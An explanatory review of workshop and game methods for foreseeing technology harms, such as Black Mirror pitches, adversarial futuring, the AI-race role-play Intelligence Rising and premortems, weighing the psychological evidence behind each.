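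*Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination* (Klassen and Fiesler, 2022) describes a classroom exercise based on the TV series *Black Mirror*. The teacher compares some episodes with recent controversies, for students who don't know the series. Small groups then choose a technology or an issue, such as online harassment or biased algorithms. They work out how it might develop, what harm could follow, and whose story would give the clearest warning. Each group writes a short blurb on a slide that looks like an episode's Netflix page and presents it to the class.

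In one accessibility course, students who had been reading about AI in hiring pitched an episode about an autistic person who doesn't make eye contact. The character struggles to impress an AI interviewer, and because all employers use the same system, one unfair interview bars them from every job. The story is close to the present except for the students' assumption that all employers would share a system.

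After the pitches, the class comes up with a "Light Mirror" by saying how people could prevent the bad future, or what would have to change for the technology to turn out well. For the hiring episode, a group might suggest a right to a human interviewer, or a rule against one company's system screening applicants for a whole industry. One instructor wanted more of this stage, to make the exercise more optimistic. Another regretted not holding a longer debrief, because many of the students' futures were so close to existing technology.

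Klassen and Fiesler interviewed 12 university instructors who had used the exercise or one like it, including two who had invented their own versions. The instructors described it as fun and engaging, and several valued it as a way to introduce technical students to ethics. One, who taught machine learning, didn't feel qualified to lecture on ethics but could run the exercise. All 12 thought practice in speculating about harms was useful. Klassen and Fiesler found most of them through social media and a list of people who had used the exercise, so their sample probably excludes teachers who tried it and disliked it.

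The instructors reported that many of the students' stories were about COVID-19, since many of the classes took place in 2020 and 2021. Others dealt with lost jobs, surveillance and medical software. In one story, an app had replaced human diagnosis and then failed to recognise a pandemic. Students often wrote about class inequality, and gender came up several times, for example in a story about stalking.

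None of the specific episodes the instructors recounted involved race. Most of the instructors said that few of their students were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, and Klassen and Fiesler suggest that a different mix of students might have told different stories. The study can't be used to test this because it relied on teachers' memories, not on the students' work. Ten of the 12 teachers described themselves as white, which may have affected what they remembered. The absence of race is still striking, because bias against people with darker skin was already a well-known failing of face recognition.

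One explanation, from the instructor Morgan Ames, is that people lean heavily on their own experience when they speculate, unless someone prompts them carefully. Ames had seen the same thing as a designer, in exercises where colleagues asked to imagine a user nearly always imagined a middle-class white person. Students from minorities may also hold back to avoid standing out. By contrast, another instructor described a particularly strong episode from a group with a non-binary student who had thought a great deal about unfairness.

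The familiar format also has drawbacks. Students who haven't seen the series, or who grew up with different science fiction, start at a disadvantage. One instructor worried about asking people to invent a dystopia in which secret police use face recognition, because some students might come from a country where the police already do this.

### What each exercise makes players do

The posture camera shows how different exercises produce different lists of harms for the same technology. The examples in this table are illustrations, except for the rules.

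| Exercise | What the player has to do | A harm it might bring out | What the group has at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Could Go Wrong? | Combine the camera with a person, event or circumstance on a card | With "blind user": a worker who turns one ear to a talking computer loses points for sitting crookedly | Pairs of cards, and notes if somebody took them |
| Judgment Call | Speak for someone else, with the rating and the principle already fixed | An office cleaner, two stars, transparency: nobody told the night staff that the cameras stay on | Two or three written reviews from each player |
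| Timelines | Change scale, from society to one life | Headline: "Insurers to accept posture scores". Post: a woman with a curved spine can no longer afford her cover | A board of headlines, and posts attached to stakeholders |
| Black Mirror Writers Room | Extend a present trend until it ruins someone's life | Employers who already monitor typing add posture, and a bad score follows a worker from job to job | One episode for each group, with ideas for preventing it |

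A team that wants to list many different harms in an hour would do better with cards than with episodes. Six groups in a Black Mirror class produce six stories, and several may be about the same harm. But an episode has to explain how the world got from the present to the future it shows, and a designer can use that explanation to decide where to intervene. A pair of cards may produce only a phrase such as "blind user, crooked posture", which will mean little to anyone who wasn't at the session.

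The exercises also differ in who decides which people get attention. In What Could Go Wrong?, whoever wrote the deck decides in advance, and a group with no card can easily go unnoticed. In Judgment Call and Timelines, the team lists the stakeholders itself, so a group left out in the first 15 minutes can stay left out for the whole session. In the Writers Room, the students choose whose story to tell, and the instructors' accounts suggest that they choose people whose troubles they already understand.

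A stakeholder card would have helped with the missing stories about race. If a player had drawn "Black job applicant", the group would have had to write a review from that applicant's perspective. But a player who knew very little about the applicant's life might have filled the gap with a stereotype, as Ames saw happen with imagined users.

Microsoft similarly concedes that designers' experience limits what they can imagine in its own game, however often they practice. Its toolkit therefore includes Community Jury, in which people whom a product would affect question its makers and work on solutions with them. The session has a neutral moderator and lasts at least an hour and a half to three hours. A team that has played Judgment Call could take its reviews to a jury and ask the real cleaners and insurers what it got wrong.

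## What do players learn when they take opposing roles?

In Fortunately/Unfortunately, a player gives bad news because the turn requires it. In Maria's story, one of the engineers had to come up with the manager who marks every message as urgent. In a role-play, someone would play that manager, with work to get done and a reason to look for a way around the safeguard, so the bad news would come from pursuing the manager's goals.

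### The UnScripted Trip

The UnScripted Trip is part card game and part role-play of this kind. Yu and colleagues designed it in 2025 to get researchers, designers and people from the car industry talking about policy for self-driving vehicles. Players first draw two cards, one that names a relationship between a person and a vehicle, such as "sidekick" or "possessive partner", and one that gives the vehicle a job, such as police car or mobile shop. They use the cards to invent a protagonist with a name, a personality and a past, and finish the sentence "Today, they are on their way to...".

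A scenario card then describes an uncertain driving situation, such as animals suddenly appearing on the motorway. The players spin one wheel to find out what the human does and another to find out how the vehicle responds. The two results may conflict, for example if the human is taking a nap when the vehicle asks them to take over. The group proposes a design that would resolve the conflict, then considers what policies that design would need.

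Yu and colleagues planned a half-day workshop for 20 to 30 people, with about 70 minutes for the game. Pairs would write the backstories, then form groups of four to six, each with an organiser, and choose one backstory to continue. Players would then answer a survey about how well the game had worked and how broad and deep the discussion had been.

The wheels create a conflict even when all the players like the car. But no player represents the sleeping driver or the car's manufacturer. The same players invent the problem and the solution, so none of them has a reason to look for flaws in the solution.

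Another weakness of the relationship cards is that Yu and colleagues took them from a review of self-driving vehicles in fiction. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of ways to think about the future of AI, Avin (2024) points out that fiction has to entertain, and that film-makers prefer machines with bodies to algorithms and networks. A deck based on fiction will probably include plenty of cars that love or betray their owners, but few that sell their owners' location data. The scenario cards offset this a little, since the organisers based them on their experience of research on autonomous vehicles.

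### Designers against policymakers

*Fostering Design-Policy Collaboration through Contestation* (Yu, Hoggenmueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called adversarial futuring, in which players oppose each other. Twelve researchers who study how people use autonomous vehicles tried it at a 2025 conference on vehicle interfaces, playing in two groups for about two hours.

Each group drew a relationship card and a job card, and wrote a story as before. It then drew a card naming a policy concern, such as privacy. The group listed what could go wrong in the story and picked one problem. Yu and colleagues borrowed from What Could Go Wrong? for the list. The group then split into designers and policymakers, and each side proposed its own fix. The policymakers had a deck of possible measures, including regulations, bans and taxes.

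In the next round, the two sides attacked each other's proposals. The policymakers had to write a policy that seemed to address the problem but undermined the design. The designers had to invent something that followed the exact wording of the policy but still did harm. Finally, each side revised its first proposal, and the whole group discussed what had changed.

The first group drew "family member" and "street-cleaning vehicle". Its story was about Bob "Bubbles", a seven-year-old adopted by an autonomous street sweeper. The group chose as its problem an argument between Bob and the sweeper, a heavy machine with a parent's authority.

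The policymakers proposed a subsidy for manufacturers whose vehicles had few conflicts with people. They needed a definition of conflict that an official could apply, so they chose "disagreements or fights involving physical or psychological harm to humans". An independent board of medical professionals would decide what counted. The designers proposed a Calm Down Mode to cool the argument, a Remote Judge to bring in a third party if it continued, and a Recall Talk to let the child and vehicle discuss it after the journey.

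The designers then undermined the subsidy by adding buttons that let people switch off the recording used to detect conflicts. The vehicle would still comply with the policy, but anyone could hide a fight from the board. The manufacturer might even collect the subsidy because its customers hid their fights.

The policymakers attacked the design with two rules. One required Calm Down Mode to start early in any conflict. Someone who is always told to calm down never gets to finish an argument, and one player expected this to cause "passive-aggressive" behaviour. The other gave the Remote Judge an oversized council, supposedly to improve its decisions, but the council would make it too slow to step in during a fight.

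Both revisions were extreme. The policymakers now required every autonomous vehicle to carry conflict-detection software written by the government, which raised questions about consent and state surveillance. The designers added a Blackout Mode that let people erase the record of a conflict. The group realized that this would let a person rewrite their shared history with the vehicle, even though the vehicle needs that history to learn and act.

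### Where the harms went

Yu and colleagues concluded that the fixes had only moved harms to other people, times and systems. For example, the quarrel between Bubbles and the sweeper came to involve medical boards and the government, and Calm Down Mode made things easier at first but delayed the resentment.

The second group's story was about Joey, a corrupt 64-year-old police officer who kept delaying his patrol car's software updates to hide his bribes, until the car updated itself and tried to enforce the law against him. The designers proposed linking all police cars through a central system. The policymakers appeared to agree, and wrote a rule that a car could operate only with a stable network connection. That rule would leave areas with poor coverage without working police cars, harming people who had nothing to do with Joey.

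The same group's policymakers proposed that each police car should have a vetted operator who had passed a test. The designers offered a hand scanner to confirm the operator's identity, but pointed out that a scan would not show how the officer had behaved since the test. The policymakers began to think about vetting that would continue throughout an officer's career.

Yu and colleagues told each side to find a harm in the other's proposal, which made it almost certain that every proposal would turn out to have one. A two-hour session with twelve people can't show that fixes always move harm around. The useful part of the result is where the harms went, because the rules did not determine that. For example, the second group thought about rural areas without being told to.

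The general finding would be more informative if the facilitator gave the attackers ten minutes and let them admit defeat, and the scribe recorded which fixes survived. A team could then compare its fixes, which it can't do if an attack always succeeds.

The workshop's evidence has other limits. All 12 players were researchers, so those playing policymakers had to imagine how policymakers think. No group discussed the same stories without roles, a comparison that would have shown how much the opposition added. The first author analysed the recordings, and the others helped to refine the interpretation.

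The strange stories can still reveal real problems. No city is likely to let a street sweeper adopt a child soon, but the story exposes a weakness in any rule that depends on recordings people can turn off. One player said the group argued "in a very realistic manner" even when its ideas felt silly.

### Workshops about conflicting values

Opposing roles can also bring out conflicts between things people value. For example, a sensor that calls for help when an older person falls makes that person safer but takes away some privacy. Nava Haghighi and colleagues ran role-play workshops on such value tensions and published the method in 2023 as *A Workshop-Based Method for Navigating Value Tensions in Collectively Speculated Worlds*.

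For the workshops, Stanford HCI's *collective speculation* web page offers a facilitation guide, slides, an information sheet about the imagined system, an evaluation rubric and a template for a deck of action cards. A team examining a different technology would have to rewrite at least the information sheet and probably the cards.

The same page has materials from a 2024 study by Jianna So and colleagues on designing health technology with older adults. Its title quotes the complaint "They Make Us Old Before We're Old". A device that looks after people can also insult them by implying that they are frail. A 30-year-old engineer playing a 75-year-old woman would probably remember her privacy and poor eyesight, but could easily miss that insult. Playing a role makes people argue for someone else's interests, but only as far as they know them.

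### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, players compete to develop advanced AI. Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and two researchers at Oxford started it in 2017 as a free-form exercise. In 2019 a larger group gave it fixed rules. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox hoped that role-plays would show plausible futures, reveal which decisions matter most and expose gaps in research.

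Usually eight to 12 people play, in teams of two or three. Two teams are the governments of the United States and China, and two are technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years and has five steps:

1. The teams negotiate.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions in its own words. China might blockade Taiwan's chip exports, or Alphabet might open research centres in Africa.
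3. Each team decides which technologies its AI researchers will work on, using a chart that shows which advances depend on which others.
4. The teams commit without knowing what the others have chosen, and may keep their own choices secret.
5. The facilitator resolves all the choices together and narrates the result. Dice settle many of them, along with each team's scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and money.

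New technologies create "concerns", harms that a team can use its actions to reduce. Global stability starts at a score of seven out of ten. The top technology on the chart is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects the impressions of the three people who ran 43 of these games between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies almost always raced each other when research was public. Governments reacted late, and the theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader. Treaties to slow down or share the work were rare and often broke down because somebody cheated.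 No team that could deploy the most advanced AI ever delayed it for safety reasons, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

A pattern in a game is evidence about competition only if the players could have avoided it. Some of the patterns the project found were partly built into the rules, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the relevant rule beside most of the patterns. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (March 2025) therefore went too far in reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition.

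| What facilitators saw | A rule that could have produced it | What the players decided |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outpaced governments | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, and gave each team two policy actions a turn | Governments could have acted early, and seldom did |
| US policy was less consistent than China's | The United States had an election every two turns, settled by dice | How a new president behaved |
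| Treaties broke down | Under an optional rule, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would cheat | Whether to cheat |
| China took over its companies more easily | Facilitators made the US team pass extra checks, for opposition in Congress or in court | Whether to try |
| Several teams reached the most advanced AI together | Teams could build on a breakthrough that a rival or the facilitator had made public | Whether to join the race |
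| China's government and its technology company acted as one team | None, since the rules presented them as separate | To sit together and plan together |
| Nobody delayed deployment | A team that waited on the last turn had no later turn in which waiting could pay off | To deploy, with the alternative in front of them |

The designers say they made the companies race ahead. This was reasonable, since they thought the real industry worked this way, but it means the first row mostly reflects their own assumption. The row about China's teams is better evidence, because no rule required them to work together. The last row falls between the two, because the players had a free choice but the end of the game may have made it an easy one.

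The facilitators could have tested one of these explanations. In 2023 they added a "policy tree" to some games, based on research into how governments could regulate advanced AI. If governments had acted earlier in those games, their slowness in the other games would have come partly from the rules or from players' lack of ideas. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the games with the policy tree out of their analysis.

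### Who was playing, and what they took away

Even patterns that don't come from a game's rules may reflect who was playing. At least 39 of the 43 games included players who worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so. Of the 35 games played at least partly in person, one took place in Singapore and the rest in Europe or the United States. The facilitators noticed that the players, who were mostly European or American, were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, and that even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

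Players acting as China's government tended to take AI safety seriously. Partly because of this, the facilitators grew more willing over the years to accept China "winning" a race, especially under an agreement that protected Western states' autonomy. But most of these players were Europeans and Americans with an interest in AI risk, and they may have brought their own concern for safety to the role.

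The games were also sparsely documented. The three facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and worked from memory for many of the others. They had also helped to design the game, swapped lessons between sessions and wrote the paper. They acknowledge that this meant "pushing narratives in particular directions", and they would like other teams to build and run similar games for comparison.

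The facilitators had the impression that many players left with changed beliefs. Players worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in early turns, and about catastrophes in later ones. They also came to accept that AI could transform society quickly. The designers had set progress faster than they themselves expected so that players would reach this conclusion. Real progress later came closer to the game's pace than the designers had foreseen, but players who left believing in rapid progress had still learned it from an assumption in the game. A game meant both to explore the future and to raise awareness of catastrophic risk will always have this problem.

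Players also saw good plans fail because other teams had their own plans, and the facilitators thought this made the players humbler about strategy. That lesson depends less on the designers' views about AI, since players would learn it in any game with four competing teams. Surveys and interviews with players would be better evidence than the facilitators' impressions. A study of that kind, led by Lara Mani, was still forthcoming when the paper appeared in February 2025.

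### Who gets a seat

A role-play about competing leaders will mostly reveal harms that come from competition. Early free-form versions of Intelligence Rising included other teams, but a team with no AI research and no authority over it had little to do and hardly affected the outcome, so the designers left such teams out. That is a reasonable choice for studying who wins the race but a poor one for finding downsides, because the people a technology harms often have little power over it. In the game, workers who lose their jobs to AI appear only as a concern or as a drop in the stability score.

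In December 2024, Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences ran a similar game, "Age of Intelligence", for 30 students, teachers and other staff. Five teams played major powers and technology companies for three hours. Two other players took outside roles, one as an environmental activist who pressed for sustainable AI and the other as a journalist looking for questionable deals to expose. With a journalist in the game, a team that cheats on a treaty has to worry about being found out by someone who is not a rival. The activist can keep raising a harm that none of the five teams gains by mentioning, such as the electricity that AI uses.

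### What realism costs

Playing against realistic opponents takes time. The table compares the players' time for each story, excluding preparation and facilitators' hours. The figures for Fortunately/Unfortunately assume five players and five rounds in the 50 minutes that the 2021 plan allowed.

| Exercise | Players and time | Stories | Player-hours per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortunately/Unfortunately | 5 for 50 minutes | 5 | Under 1 |
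| What Could Go Wrong? | 5 for 90 minutes | 3 to 8 | About 1 to 2.5 |
| The UnScripted Trip | 4 to 6 for 70 minutes | 1 | About 5 to 7 |
| Adversarial futuring | 12 for 2 hours | 2 | 12 |
| Intelligence Rising | 8 to 12 for about 4.5 hours | 1 | About 36 to 54 |

Counting stories understates what the longer games find, because more happens in each story. By a rough count, the first group in the adversarial workshop started with one problem and uncovered five more: hidden conflicts, government surveillance, suppressed arguments, a council too slow to act and erased memories. Counted this way, the group took about two player-hours per problem, similar to a card game. But all six problems were about quarrels between one child and one vehicle, while card players would have moved on to something else.

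Intelligence Rising also needs a more knowledgeable facilitator than Fortunately/Unfortunately, where anyone can keep time and write down the lines. Its players can try anything, so the facilitator has to decide on the spot whether a cyberattack succeeds or whether Congress would block the takeover of a company. This takes some knowledge of AI research, business and international relations, and all three facilitators in the study had doctorates. They recruited new facilitators through their professional networks, which limited the range of views. They also found that when everyone was in the same room, players were more creative and it was easier to keep track of the whole story.

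Preparing a game can take longer than playing it. The Cambridge researchers worked with specialists in AI governance, risk communication and game design, and their game now has five versions for different audiences, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe full-scale wargames as the most demanding format. These last for days, sometimes more than a week, and can take from a few months to over a year to plan, with extra staff to judge moves and take notes. The least demanding are decision games, in which a facilitator gives players a situation, asks what they would do and questions their reasons. Those last an hour or two and work well online.

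A product team can use opposing roles without running a full game. The attack round in adversarial futuring needs only two sides, a written remedy, and an instruction to cause harm while obeying it. A team could use cards for the first hour to find many different harms, then save the attack round for the few remedies it intends to build. In Maria's case, one person would defend the urgent mark while another played the manager, who would soon find that the car never checks who is allowed to use the mark.

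## Why might alternating good and bad news find more than listing risks?

The five people who invented Maria's bad journey could have spent the time listing every risk they could think of on a whiteboard. Anyone who asks a team to play Fortunately/Unfortunately instead needs a reason to expect the game to find more downsides.

A player who says "unfortunately, she misses the lorry" states the harm as a fact, and people may explain a definite failure more fully than a possible one. Alternating also makes players who like the product speak against it, which should weaken the habit of noticing only evidence in its favour. Since everybody gets the same instruction, no one has to volunteer as the pessimist. The good news may help too, because a remedy such as the urgent mark can cause harms of its own.

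Psychologists and management researchers have tested most of these ideas separately, usually with students and on tasks unrelated to harm from technology.

### Treating the failure as a fact

In *Back to the Future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events that were either certain or only possible, and either past or future. Certainty mattered more than timing. People gave longer explanations for certain events and relied more on specific episodes. Collins, in *The premortem*, says people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that the event had definitely happened. Researchers call this way of thinking prospective hindsight.

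The psychologist Gary Klein used the idea in an exercise for project teams, the premortem, which he described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. The leader explains the plan, announces that it has failed spectacularly, and asks everyone to work alone, writing down every reason they can think of. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason at a time until the list is complete. The manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a member of a military software project who had been silent until then said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem, but had been reluctant to mention it.

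Klein cited the 1989 research by Mitchell and colleagues as showing a 30% gain in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". Collins points out that they counted the reasons and did not assess their quality. Someone who would have listed 10 reasons might list 13, but the extra three could all be wrong.

The finding also applies to the game less well than it seems to. In a premortem, everybody treats the failure as having happened and works backwards to its causes. In Fortunately/Unfortunately, a bad event lasts for one line before the next player moves the story on. Nobody in Maria's round had to explain why the assistant started reading at that moment. A facilitator who wants the benefit of hindsight could stop at an "unfortunately" line and ask for three ways it could have come about. Banning the word "might" would also help, since certainty made the difference in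 the experiment.

### Less confidence or more risks?

Most later experiments measured how people felt about a plan, which is easier than judging their objections to it. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. According to Collins, students who did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. The students then suggested solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group.

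Students who listed pros and cons lost about as much confidence as those who listed only cons, so adding good news to the bad had no obvious advantage. Confidence rose afterwards even though nobody had tried the solutions out. A round of the game that ends on "fortunately" could likewise reassure a team with a remedy that someone has just made up.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, tested whether imagining success would have the same effect as imagining failure. They gave 53 students an email in which a university's IT department reported a possible security breach and told them to change their passwords within five days. One group did a premortem, imagining that the plan had completely failed. Another imagined that it had completely succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only the premortem group differed from the control group, and the effect on confidence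 was large, at 0.81 standard deviations. In a second experiment with 43 students, those who did the premortem alone and those who did it in groups did not differ significantly in confidence. Keysor and colleagues concluded that the small change in procedure led to better ideas, but they measured only confidence and understanding.

Asking for too many reasons can undo the effect. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either three or 12 thoughts about success or failure, before an exam or just after they learned their grades. Listing three ways to fail was easy and made students less sure of themselves. Listing 12 was hard, and the difficulty led students to think failure was unlikely. This favours the game a little, since five players who say one line each in five rounds supply only two or three bad lines apiece. But a team that wants a long list of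 harms would rather have the 12, even if writing them leaves people more confident.

Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found a different side effect in work with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer. People who imagined failing blamed things outside their control, such as weather and luck. Across three studies and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined a bad result and explained it, while others imagined a good one. The premortem reduced overconfidence, but it didn't make people more likely to take action to improve their results.

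A product team could fall into the same habit. In Maria's story, player 5 blamed the manager who marked everything urgent. The carmaker can't control managers, but it can decide who is allowed to use the urgent mark. A team that stops at "people will misuse it" has identified a harm but excused itself from preventing it. For each bad line, the scribe should ask which part the makers could have prevented.

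The best evidence about finding risks comes from *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, 2018), a thesis that compared the premortem with ordinary brainstorming. Gallop and colleagues first published the experiment, which Collins describes, in 2016. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave every team the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had only a contact fuse. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

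The plan came from a real case, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which technique a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. Risks that scored above 70 on both counted as "quality" risks. The premortem teams found significantly more of these, and more of the risks that had gone unforeseen in the real case. But 101 people in teams of that size make only 17 to 25 teams, roughly ten for each technique, so a few unusually good teams could have affected the result.

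Experience at work also supports premortems, though with less to compare it against. EFCOG, a group of contractors who run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and recommended the technique. The reviewers had chosen it because it had already impressed people there. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams, with 68 members in total, that were making games over a year. The teams found an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Five rounds of Fortunately/Unfortunately would produce a similar number of bad lines, so the game has no obvious advantage in number.

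The teams' reasons mostly concerned poor execution, bad communication and overcomplicated designs, as one would expect from people explaining why a project failed. But a product can succeed and still hurt people. Apple's AirTag worked as intended, and a premortem that began "the AirTag has failed" might have led to a discussion of battery life. A team looking for downsides should start from a different disaster, for example that the product sold well and someone whose life it ruined is now testifying in court.

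### Arguing against one's own side

Making people consider a specific opposite possibility improves their judgement much more than telling them to be fair. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, attributed several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In their first experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether it deters murder. People in this position usually rate the study they agree with as better and become more convinced of their original view.

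Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 participants in total. In one, they asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible when judging a study. They asked others to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the other conclusion. The second instruction corrected the bias much better. In the other experiment, participants chose questions to find out whether someone had a particular personality trait, such as being outgoing. Considering the opposite again worked better than trying to be fair.

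The experiment provides good support for making players say "unfortunately" rather than asking them to keep an open mind about risks. But its participants reversed their own reasoning, whereas a player in the game responds to the last line of a story, which may have little to do with what that player believes. An engineer who trusts the car's sensors can say "unfortunately, the school closes early" without ever questioning the sensors.

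*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites work by Edward Hirt and Keith Markman, who found that considering any alternative outcome had benefits similar to those of considering the opposite. A facilitator's question about what else could have happened at an earlier line may therefore help as much as the next "unfortunately" line.

In *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015) treat prospective hindsight as a modified, possibly better version of thinking of the opposite, though they say it needs more research. They also describe a study showing how much a plain list can miss. Master's students in business listed everything that mattered to them in choosing a summer internship, then saw a master list that included other people's ideas. The average student ticked 15 items as relevant but had thought of only about half of them. When asked why in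 a follow-up study, about half the participants said they had concentrated on one category and so overlooked others.

A change of viewpoint would help such people, but the game only switches between good and bad, and the story stays about Maria and messages. Soll and colleagues report that people think of more options when they consider their objectives one at a time. A player who draws "privacy" and then "fairness" in Judgment Call comes closer to doing this than a player of the alternating game does.

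### Appointed critics and sincere ones

Managers have long tried to get the same benefit by appointing somebody to disagree. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup attacks a plan. In dialectical inquiry, one subgroup proposes a plan and states its assumptions, another builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate them. Studies usually compare both methods with a consensus group, which talks until everybody agrees.

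Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in a laboratory study of strategic decisions. Groups using either of the first two methods, which both rely on conflict, made better recommendations than the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with rising middle managers, and the conflict groups again made better decisions.

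According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis also found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that both techniques led to better results than simply following an expert's advice. The two techniques are harder to rank. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, warned that the order in which people received the material could have affected earlier comparisons.

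These experiments scored decisions, which may improve because people notice more dangers or because they weigh the same dangers more carefully. The results are therefore little evidence of how many harms people would list. Conflict also has drawbacks. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports an experiment with teams whose members each held different pieces of the information they needed. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than free discussion, but also to more personal friction, which could make a team less willing to carry out its decision. De Dreu and Weingart add that the benefits of disagreement disappear quickly as it becomes more intense.

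The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that a group could get the benefits of dissent by assigning someone to dissent. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared three kinds of devil's advocate with a person who really disagreed with the majority. The group knew that one advocate privately agreed with the role, knew that another privately disagreed, and did not know what the third thought. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three. A group can dismiss an advocate as only doing a job, but someone who objects despite annoying everyone probably has a reason.

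Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, calls the research on devil's advocates mixed, and Nemeth's result may explain part of the disagreement. An advocate is better than silence when nobody has doubts or nobody will admit to them, but when somebody does have doubts, appointing someone else to play the critic may leave the real critic unheard.

Fortunately/Unfortunately avoids that last problem because every player has to supply bad news, so no one becomes the team's official pessimist. An engineer who has worried about distraction for months can say so on a turn that calls for it. But colleagues will hear the worry as one more move in a game, with no more weight than the line about the school, and Nemeth's experiment suggests that people think harder when they can see that a speaker believes what they are saying.

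The group can restore some of that weight after the round. Each player could mark the lines they would still defend outside the game and explain one of them. This shows which objections players sincerely hold, while the invented ones stay on the board as ideas.

### Keeping the good and the bad apart

Other workshops put good and bad news in separate phases. The best known is the future workshop, which the Austrian writer Robert Jungk developed, later with Norbert Müllert, so that ordinary citizens could take part in planning. In the criticism phase, participants collect complaints about a situation. In the fantasy phase, they turn the complaints into wishes and imagine solutions as if money, power and technology were no obstacle. In the implementation phase, they work out which ideas could work in practice and plan a project.

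Drivers discussing messages in this way might complain that their employers expect answers at all hours. Their fantasy could be a car that nobody can reach except in an emergency. During implementation they would have to ask who decides what an emergency is, which would probably lead them to the urgent mark. They would also have had much longer to describe what is wrong with working life than player 1 had to describe one badly timed message.

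Unlike alternation, separate phases let people stay with a problem. But the workshop starts from what already troubles people, and a new technology has not troubled anyone yet. Remedies also come late in the workshop. The implementation phase should catch a remedy that nobody can build or pay for, but it may let through one that works perfectly and that a manager can abuse. In the game, the next player looks for that abuse.

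Starting from an ideal can also turn up harms. *Experiencing Utopia. A Positive Approach to Design Fiction* (Dörrenbächer, Laschke and colleagues, 2020) objects that stories about future products are too often ironic and frightening. The designers asked five people to complete the sentence "In a sustainable society I feel positive, because", and got about 20 answers, such as being able to help others with one's own possessions. The group discussed technology only after this step. One participant invented Hyperpipe, a network of pipes for sending goods between households.

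The group then acted it out. A salesperson persuaded the mayor of a small town to invest, and a couple sent winter clothes to people who asked for them. Conflicts soon appeared, beginning with the couple's disagreement about what to share, and the organisers sometimes had to change the ideal to keep everybody almost happy. Finally, the players gave their verdicts on camera, in character. The mayor praised the sharing but had noticed that people rarely left their houses any more, and worried about the town's public life. Nobody had asked for that downside, which follows from Hyperpipe working well. The workshop had only five participants and no comparison group, so it shows that a utopia can help people find harms, but not how often it does.

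A similar order appears in mental contrasting, a motivation technique from the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen in which people first picture the future they want and then the obstacles in the way. In Oettingen's experiments, the reverse order did not have the same effect on people's commitment to their goals. *Tackling upcoming projects* adapts the technique for teams as an "event preview", in which members discuss the outcome they want together with the pitfalls. Its designers assume that the conversation will uncover more of those pitfalls. If the order matters for finding harms too, a round should open with "fortunately", as Maria's did.

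| Method | When harms come up | What people do with a harm | How a session ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortunately/Unfortunately | On every second line | The next player repairs it or moves on | On whichever word falls last |
| Premortem | At the start, in private writing | The manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan | With a revised plan |
| Future workshop | At the start, as complaints about the present | The group turns it into a wish | With a project to carry out |
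| Utopia-first workshop | While people act out the ideal | They change the ideal, or criticise it in character | With several verdicts on one ideal |

### A fair test of alternation

None of these experiments had people take turns writing good and bad lines, so none compares alternation with listing risks. The closest is the flu study, where students who wrote pros and cons lost no more confidence than students who wrote only cons. But the students did not build on one another's remedies, which is the part of the game that seems most likely to find something new.

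Alternation also has drawbacks that a list avoids. A joke wastes only one line on a list, but in a story the next player has to respond to it. An easy "fortunately" can also make players drop a harm that would have stayed on a list until someone crossed it out.

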